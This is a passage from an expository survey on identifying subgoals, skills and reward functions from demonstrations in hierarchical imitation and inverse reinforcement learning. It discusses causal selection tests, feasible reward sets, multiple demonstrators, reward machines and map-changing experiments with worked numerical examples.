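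- A *common cause* affects both the state and the action, as the weather might.
- An *intermediate step* is affected by the state and in turn affects the action.
- A *selection variable* is a common effect of the state and the action, and the data include only cases in which it has a particular value.

They argue that subgoals are selection variables, because actions bring about the subgoal and the recordings show only the actions that did so.

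Selecting data can make two things correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose a demonstrator stands to the left or right of a door and then steps left or right, with all four combinations equally likely. Knowing the position doesn't help us predict the step. But if we keep only the runs that reach the door, the demonstrator always steps right from the left side and left from the right side, so we can predict the step perfectly from the position.

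Qiu and colleagues use three tests, each of which asks whether two quantities remain related once we know certain others:

- The *state–action test* asks whether the state and the action are still related once we know the hidden variable. Under selection they are. A common cause or an intermediate step would account for the whole relationship, leaving none.
- The *next-action test* asks whether the current subgoal still helps to predict the next action once we know the next subgoal. Under selection it does.
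- The *next-state test* asks whether the current subgoal still helps to predict the next state once we know the current state and action. Under selection it does not, but a common cause might.

A positive state–action test is enough to prove selection if two assumptions hold. The hidden variable must have only one of the three roles, and the same role at every step, and the independences in the data must be exactly those that the causal diagram implies. If several kinds of hidden variable may be present together, a positive test shows only that at least one of them is a selection variable.

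### The possibility the tests leave out

None of the three diagrams has an arrow from the state to the action. The ordinary options model has one, because the state and the current option together cause the action. In that model, the state and action remain related once we know the option, the current option helps predict the next action through its effect on the next state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. It therefore gives the same results as selection on all three tests.

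Qiu and colleagues exclude this model by arguing that a policy describes an inference from state to action, not a direct cause. The theorem identifies the kind of hidden variable only if we accept this argument.

In their own artificial data, the subgoal was the next colour in a sequence, and they computed each action as the difference between the state and that subgoal. The subgoal therefore helped to cause the action, as in the ordinary model, but the tests gave the results expected under selection.

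The state–action test also can't distinguish one level of subgoals from several. Qiu and colleagues prove that the test remains valid when subgoals serve higher subgoals, so a positive result is compatible with either.

### Testing with a variable nobody observed

All three tests use the subgoal, which ordinary demonstrations don't record. Qiu and colleagues knew the subgoal in the colour data because they had generated it. They also tested 100 recordings of a simulated car, 50 for each of two routes.

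| Test | p-value, colours | p-values, driving |
|---|---|---|
| State–action | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Next-action | 0.00 | 0.0000001 and 0.008 |
| Next-state | 0.99 | 0.40 and 0.65 |

A low p-value is evidence of a relationship, and a high one means the test detected none. One driving figure comes from analysing time steps separately, and the other from analysing them together. The paper does not explain how Qiu and colleagues assigned a subgoal to each step of the driving recordings. They knew each car's route, which may have served as the subgoal, but a researcher with unlabelled recordings would not know the route.

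Estimating the subgoal first could produce a false positive. Suppose a hidden common cause is 0 or 1, and the state and action both copy it. Once we know its true value, neither varies, so they show no relationship. But if our estimate is wrong one time in ten, then among the steps we label 1, the state and action are both 1 nine times out of ten and both 0 otherwise. They are perfectly correlated within that group, so the test wrongly indicates selection.

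*Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by testing only observed events. Suppose event C affects a later event B, and we want to know how an earlier event A is linked to B. If A affects B directly, A and C are both causes of B, so they become related once we know B. If selection links A and B, knowing B removes the relationship between A and C. This test works only if the events' connections meet certain conditions, such as the absence of certain other links. It can show which events selection connects, but not where a skill begins or ends.

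### Where the subtasks come from

Even if subgoals are selection variables, the tests do not show how many there are or when each one applies, so Qiu and colleagues add a definition. They look for the smallest number of options that can generate every segment, and require different options wherever two segments call for different behaviour in the same state. In the side-room example, this definition gives two options but does not single out one of the six divisions, which mostly differ in when those options stop and restart.

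Their algorithm makes the choice with *matrix factorisation*. It arranges the states and actions in a table with one column per time step, then approximates the table by adding together a few patterns, each starting at certain times. It minimises the squared error plus penalties for start markers that are not close to 0 or 1, for too many starts, and for different patterns that explain the same stretch of data.

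The algorithm receives the number of patterns and their maximum length in advance. Qiu and colleagues gave it the true number for best performance, though they expect an upper limit to work too. On videos made of three-frame patterns, it scored an F1 of 0.99 for detecting boundaries, but the maximum length was set to three, which had already excluded six-frame skills. On sequences made of two ten-frame patterns, it recovered both patterns with the number set to two and the maximum length set to ten. Shorter skills, one for each colour, could also have produced those sequences if the high-level policy remembered the order.

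In the driving data, the algorithm divided each recording into three parts at the two places where the routes cross. In a simulated kitchen, a program trained with the algorithm's subtasks earned more reward on new combinations of tasks than three other methods did. As with the Minecraft segments, this result is evidence that the subtasks are useful, but not that the demonstrators used them.

Other theorems also prove less than they may appear to. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) identifies its motifs, or basic patterns of behaviour, only up to an invertible transformation. If behaviour combines two motifs, their sum and difference can describe it equally well, so the individual motifs need not correspond to separate skills. *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) uses a similar definition of identification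 for high-level actions in videos.

### Choosing and confirming

An assumption can single out one explanation even when the recorded demonstrations don't confirm it. To check whether they do, we can ask whether the method would have produced a different explanation if a different one had been true.

Two of the assumptions in the first table, a minimum of two moves per part and a shortest path to the end of each part, select the errand explanation from the original recording alone. They would also select it if the demonstrator had planned a round trip, because the recording would be exactly the same. Their agreement on the errand is therefore not evidence against the round trip.

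Confirming an explanation requires independent evidence for the assumption that favors it. For example, if earlier observations showed that this demonstrator never takes a longer route than necessary to any subgoal, efficient pursuit would give us a reason to believe the errand explanation. Without such evidence, we can conclude only that if the demonstrator pursued each subgoal efficiently and had as few subgoals as possible, the boundary was at X.

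### Keeping the whole set

The alternative is to report every explanation that fits, for example by giving a *posterior*, the probability of each explanation after seeing the data. But the relative probabilities of explanations that fit equally well still come entirely from the prior. An observer who starts out thinking the errand four times as probable as the round trip will still think so after a thousand identical recordings. Reporting the results for several priors shows this dependence.

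In inverse reinforcement learning, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. The members of this set have no weights, and all are equally plausible candidates for the true reward.

In the earlier example with two corridors, the demonstrator went through X despite an extra cost of 4. If a one-time reward at X is the only unknown, the feasible set contains every reward of at least 4. If the demonstrator may have fallen short of the best possible result by up to 1, the set contains every reward of at least 3.

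*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators who share the same true reward. Each has a stated limit on how far they fall short of optimal, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Suppose a second demonstrator takes the short corridor and falls short by at most 3. The reward at X can then be at most 7, and since the first demonstrator set a minimum of 4, it must lie between 4 and 7. Adding another demonstrator can narrow this range but cannot widen it. If a stated limit is too low, however, the remaining rewards may not include the true one.

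Kim and colleagues also calculate how badly behaviour that is optimal under the true reward could do under any reward in the set. If it is optimal under all of them, we don't need to know which one is true. The set still contains degenerate rewards, such as one that is the same for every state and action and so makes all behaviour equally good.

Finding the whole set can be impractical. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn the set efficiently in large state spaces without further assumptions. They instead score a given reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result under that reward. A similar score might work for hierarchies, since checking whether one proposed tree fits is much easier than listing all 103,049 trees for ten actions.

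### What two explanations agree on

The errand and round-trip explanations form a set of two. To compare their predictions, we can assume that the demonstrator takes the shortest route from each stop to the next. Under the errand explanation, the demonstrator goes to X and then to G, and under the round-trip explanation, to X, back to D and then to G.

| Question | Errand | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
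| What is the next route from S? | S-D-X-D-G | S-D-X-D-G |
| What is the route when starting in X? | X-D-G | X-D-G |
| How many parts are there? | 2 | 2 |
| How many moves come before the change of skill? | 2 | 3 |
| What is the route from S if a new door links X to G? | S-D-X-G | S-D-X-D-G |

The first three answers hold whichever explanation is true, including the prediction for a starting point the demonstrator has not tried. The skill changes after either two or three moves, so the timing of the change is partially identified. The explanations disagree about the new door, but a helper who needs to meet the demonstrator can still wait in X, because both routes go there.

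These conclusions depend on the set being complete. If we restore the other four divisions, we can conclude only that there are at least two parts, with a boundary between the first and second departures from D. If we also allow skills with memory, one part is enough, so even that boundary is uncertain. The only answer in the table that is still certain is then the next route from S.

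## Which additional data could tell equivalent explanations apart?

Demonstrations recorded after adding a door from X to G would distinguish the errand explanation from the round-trip one, which no number of recordings on the old map can do. Data from different demonstrators, or recordings of more than states and actions, might also help. The theory is most complete for demonstrators who have a reward function but no subgoals.

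### Every reward that fits one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by λ. The resulting policy is the softmax rule with β = 1/λ. The observer knows this policy exactly, as well as λ, the discount factor γ and how the world responds to each action. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

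r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where π is the policy, the sum is over possible next states s′, and v(s) is the total value that the demonstrator expects from state s onwards. The policy does not reveal v. The observer can choose any number for each state, and each set of choices gives a different reward function that fits the policy.

Suppose a demonstrator can stay in room A or B or move to the other one, and always chooses evenly between staying and moving. One explanation is that all actions earn the same. But with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, we can also suppose that being in B is worth 10 more than being in A. Ignoring a constant, the formula then gives these rewards:

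- staying in A earns 0;
- moving from A to B costs 9;
- staying in B earns 1;
- moving from B to A earns 10.

Moving to B gives a reward of −9 now and leads to a position worth 10 one step later, which is worth 9 when discounted to the present. These cancel out, so the demonstrator is indifferent between the two rooms, just as if all actions earned the same reward.

### Adding a second demonstrator

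Suppose a second demonstrator has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. If all actions earn the same, this demonstrator also chooses evenly. Under the other rewards, the reward of 10 is worth only 5 one step earlier, which is less than the loss of 9. The second demonstrator would choose to be in A about 98 per cent of the time, so watching both demonstrators tells the two explanations apart.

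Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second policy, under a different discount factor or in a different environment, can determine the reward function up to an added constant. Each policy gives its own formula for the same rewards. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. If these equations are varied enough, they determine the rewards up to that constant.

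*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. With *n* states, there must be 2*n* − 1 independent equations. In all 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, there were 35, exactly the number required.

A second discount factor does not always help. Suppose every action in the five-cell corridor moves the demonstrator one cell, so the demonstrator can't wait and always alternates between odd and even cells. A bonus for visiting an odd cell then arrives every second step whatever the demonstrator does, so it can't affect any choice at any discount factor. If the demonstrator could wait, a second discount factor would be enough.

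Rolland and colleagues prove a more general negative result. If a variable, such as the weather, changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state, no number of demonstrators can reveal how much reward comes from that variable alone. For example, if the tea maker simply enjoys rainy days, this will not show in how they make tea.

However, the observer may not need the exact rewards. In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, wind pushed the demonstrators around a grid, and each faced a different mix of wind directions. Demonstrators beyond the fourth added no information, and the rewards were still not identifiable. But the rewards the program recovered were enough to work out the best behaviour under a new mix of winds.

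### Choosing what the demonstrator faces

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts. They assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally and that rewards depend only on the state.

Their first method allows the observer to build any environment at all, and has two stages:

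1. Let the demonstrator choose between pairs of states, eliminating half of the candidates each time, until only the best state remains. Do the same to find the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

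One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, about 24 environments are enough to find every reward to within a thousandth of the reward range.

An observer who can only move walls has less control. Amin and Singh simulated this with 10 by 10 mazes in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the largest error in any cell's estimated reward. With a single maze, even the lowest error was above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was about 0.27 when a program chose each maze to rule out as many rewards as possible, and about 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking mazes at random.

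One of their examples resembles the problem of subgoals. An agent always takes a shortest path to *x*, and prefers one through *y* when it can choose. The agent may care only about *x*, or may also get a smaller reward at *y*. Its behavior in the original maze fits both explanations, but moving the walls can tell them apart. In one altered maze, the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away.

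### What carries over to subgoals?

These theorems concern rewards that depend only on the current state or action. A one-time reward at X also depends on whether the demonstrator has already been there. A *reward machine* can represent this dependence with nodes. Events such as reaching X move the machine from one node to another, and the reward depends on the current node.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that the observer can recognise the relevant events and knows what the demonstrator would do after every possible sequence of them, up to some length. If the sequences are long enough, the algorithm recovers the reward machine up to an equivalence class. The length needed depends on the number of states in the world and an upper limit on the number of nodes in the reward machine.

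In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the observer does not know the relevant events either. The paper calls two reward machines *policy-equivalent* in an environment if they have the same optimal policies after every history, and calls a machine *minimal* if no equivalent machine has fewer nodes. We can write the errand explanation as a machine that rewards X and then G, and the round trip as one that rewards X, then D, then G. They are policy-equivalent on the original map because the only way out of X is through D. The errand machine has fewer nodes, but choosing it for that reason is a preference, as in the previous section.

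A reward machine specifies what earns a reward and in what order, but not how the demonstrator plans. The demonstrator could follow it by planning the whole route at once, with no options or boundaries. No theorem like Cao and colleagues' seems to cover options or nested hierarchies, though one may exist under another name.

The strategy behind these results may still be useful for subgoals. Each result comes from comparing situations that share something, such as their rewards, but differ in a known way.

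### Opening a bypass

In the five-cell corridor, all eight sets of subgoals produce the path 1-2-3-4-5. Suppose we open a door between cells 2 and 4, so the demonstrator can skip cell 3. If cell 3 is not a subgoal, the demonstrator will now take 1-2-4-5, which is one step shorter. Otherwise, the path will stay the same.

This change separates the four sets that include cell 3 from the four that do not. We can test cell 2 by closing that door and opening one between cells 1 and 3, and test cell 4 with a door between cells 3 and 5. Three recordings therefore identify the set if the subgoals stay the same and the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In a corridor of 22 cells, 20 recordings would be enough to identify the set from more than a million.

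The test also works if the demonstrator makes mistakes. With the softmax rule, β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, the chances of each move from cell 2 are as follows.

| Current target | To cell 3 | Through the door to cell 4 | Back to cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Cell 5 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

If cell 3 is the subgoal, it takes about seven of these choices, on average, to make that explanation 20 times as likely as the one with no subgoal. Without the door, the same choices would provide no evidence unless the demonstrator discounted, and even then the earlier example required about 400 choices.

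### The subgoals might change too

The bypass test assumes that the demonstrator keeps the same subgoals after the door opens. This is reasonable if cell 3 contains something the demonstrator has to collect, but less so if the demonstrator chose cell 3 to make planning easier.

In the study by Correa, Ho and colleagues, people tended to name subgoals that lay on many shortest routes. In the original corridor, cell 3 lies between four pairs of other cells. Once the door is open, it is not on the shortest route between any pair. A demonstrator who had been using cell 3 as a convenient waypoint might therefore take the door instead, and an observer would wrongly conclude that cell 3 had never been a subgoal.

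Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's related criticism of economic models. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model of their old decisions may not predict their new ones. Cao and colleagues therefore try to recover rewards, which may stay the same when decisions change. A required errand is more like a reward, while a waypoint chosen for convenience is more like a decision rule.

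Continuing to visit cell 3 is stronger evidence than taking the door, but still not conclusive. The demonstrator may not have noticed the door, may be following a habit, or may find something rewarding in cell 3. Showing the demonstrator the door beforehand rules out the first possibility, but also gives them a chance to choose new subgoals.

Researchers could check the assumption by assigning subgoals to some demonstrators, changing the map and counting how many demonstrators keep their subgoals. This would measure only how well assigned subgoals persist, and people may abandon subgoals they chose themselves more easily.

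### Demonstrators with different habits

Comparing demonstrators does not require changing the map. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses this approach to recover actions from recordings that include only the demonstrator's observations and identity.

In one example, a video shows a television changing channels. The set may be faulty, or someone off-screen may be using a remote control. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the television is probably responsible. If it changes more often for some viewers, their choices probably explain the difference, provided viewers can affect the television only through their actions.

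Data from a single demonstrator isn't enough to tell equivalent explanations apart. Suppose the next observation is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The demonstrator may choose equally often between two hidden actions, one that always leads to 1 and one that always leads to 2. Or the first action may lead to 1 only three-quarters of the time and to 2 otherwise, with the reverse for the second. Both explanations predict the same even split.

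With several demonstrators, the probability of each next observation is

P(next | current, demonstrator) = Σ P(next | current, action) × P(action | current, demonstrator)

where the sum is over hidden actions. Schur proves that these probabilities determine the actions' effects and each demonstrator's policy, up to renaming the actions. The main assumptions are that:

- the number of hidden actions is known, and there are at least as many demonstrators;
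- each action has the same effects for every demonstrator;
- no action's effects are a weighted combination of the others';
- the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered", meaning that they differ enough in a precise geometric sense.

The last assumption is demanding because it implies that, for every observation, each action has some demonstrator who never takes it. With two hidden actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second. Softmax demonstrators do not meet this requirement because they take every action with nonzero probability.

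The names of the actions could also differ from one observation to the next. Schur shows that this can't happen if the observations form a connected space and the actions' effects vary smoothly across it. A few labelled actions are then enough to determine the names everywhere. A grid has no such smoothness, so the observer might need labels in every cell.

### Shared skills

We can apply Schur's equation to skills by replacing the hidden action with the skill in progress and the next observation with the recorded action. This works only if demonstrators carry out each skill in the same way but use the skills in different proportions. There must also be at least as many possible actions as skills, so with four moves on a grid we could identify at most four skills. We would learn what each skill does in each state, but not when a demonstrator started or stopped using it.

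If we already know how often the demonstrators switch, however, comparing them can also reveal how often skills end. With two options, switching rates of 0.2 and 0.3 left h₁, the probability of choosing option 1, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose a second demonstrator has the same termination probabilities but different preferences, and switches from option 1 to 2 at a rate of 0.3 and back at a rate of 0.15. Writing h₁′ for the second demonstrator's probability of choosing option 1, we have

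first demonstrator: b₁(1 − h₁) = 0.2 and b₂h₁ = 0.3

second demonstrator: b₁(1 − h₁′) = 0.3 and b₂h₁′ = 0.15

Dividing the equations for b₂ gives h₁ = 2h₁′. Dividing the equations for b₁ gives 1 − h₁ = ⅔(1 − h₁′). The only solution is h₁ = 0.5 and h₁′ = 0.25, which gives b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.6. Adding the second demonstrator's data therefore distinguishes explanations that no amount of data from the first could tell apart.

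This works only if the demonstrators differ in their choices and share the same termination probabilities. If each has their own termination probabilities, there are six unknowns but still only four equations.

### Hidden context in short recordings

In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a recording an observer needs to recover a changing hidden context, such as the wind or a robot's current target. Their theorem uses four consecutive state-action pairs: two before the moment of interest, one at that moment and one after it. These pairs determine the probabilities of the possible contexts, up to an invertible transformation. If the contexts form a list, the transformation only renames them.

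The proof follows the same approach as Hu and Shum's and has similar conditions. The present must contain all the past information that matters for what happens next. Different contexts must also affect the observations in distinguishable ways, and certain changes from one observation to the next must be possible under every context. For example, a skill that never moves left may violate the last condition if other skills do move left.

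Feng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot in changing wind. The method estimated the wind less accurately when it could not use later observations. Blocks of about 6 to 20 steps worked better in practice than the four-step blocks in the theorem.

In Feng and colleagues' model, the next context, such as the wind, depends only on the current one, whatever the robot does. But a subgoal usually ends because the demonstrator has reached it, so the next subgoal also depends on the state. Hu and Shum's theorem allows for this. Feng and colleagues' model does not, so their result is more relevant to a demonstrator whose aims change on a schedule or at random than to one working through a list of errands.

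### Interruptions, pauses and reports

Other kinds of data could help with ties that new maps or demonstrators leave unresolved.

| Additional data | What they could separate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| New starting point | aiming for the centre or avoiding the corners | subgoals do not depend on the start |
| New final goal | a place visited on every journey or only on the way to one goal | subgoals do not depend on the final goal |
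| Interruption with news | one long skill or a skill that keeps restarting | the demonstrator reacts only at boundaries |
| Pauses | deciding early or late | choosing takes noticeable time |
| Labels | different boundaries and groupings | the labeller knows the demonstrator's plan |
| Verbal reports | deciding early or late | the person remembers and doesn't invent an answer |

An interruption can test how committed the demonstrator is to the current option. Suppose the demonstrator is using option 1 when we announce that only option 2 will earn a reward from now on. A demonstrator who can respond only when the current option ends will switch with probability b₁ at each step. In the earlier table of equivalent explanations, b₁ ranged from 0.29 to 1, so the switch would take 3.5 steps on average at the lowest value and one step at the highest.

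We could test the tea maker in the same way by mentioning, while the kettle is heating, that the glasses are cleaner than the mugs. Someone who has not yet decided may be more likely to take a glass, while someone who has already chosen a mug may stick with it. But as in the bypass test, taking a glass right away wouldn't prove that the person had no plan, because people can abandon a plan when they hear something new.

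Pauses are easier to collect because many recordings already include the time of each action. If each new choice takes half a second, 100 steps with 75 boundaries will take 13.5 seconds longer than 100 steps with 48. The observer would need to know how long the actions alone take and to exclude other causes of delay, such as waiting for water to boil, which probably explains the tea maker's longest pause.

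Labels are most useful when they come from the demonstrator's own program, since an annotator may be guessing at the plan. A person can say when they made a decision, but the studies of subgoal questions and brain responses show how hard it is to link such evidence to a particular journey.

Several tests with different weaknesses would be more convincing than one. If the demonstrator still visits cell 3 after the bypass opens, goes back to it when starting in cell 4, and mentions it when asked, cell 3 is probably important to them. These results would still not show whether the demonstrator treats visiting it as a separate task or as one condition in a plan for the whole journey.

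### Groupings that make no difference

Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the optimal behaviour. They compare this rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars, and argue that equivalent functions are different ways of writing the same incentives. They note that no series of experiments can rule out the degenerate reward function that is the same everywhere.

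We can extend their definition by calling two hierarchies behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every situation, including new maps, interruptions, changes to the equipment and questions about the plan. For example, adding the "do everything" option on top of a hierarchy never changes the demonstrator's behaviour.

How someone groups steps into subgoals might affect what they do. A tea maker who groups filling the kettle and switching it on as "get hot water" may skip both steps when there is already hot water in a flask, but one without that group could have learned to do the same. If the two tea makers would behave identically in every possible situation, no behavioural evidence can show which one has the group.

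The grouping could still be visible in a program's code. In a person, it might correspond to some difference in the brain, but we could not learn from behaviour which difference to look for. Quine would have asked what it means to say that such a person has the grouping at all.
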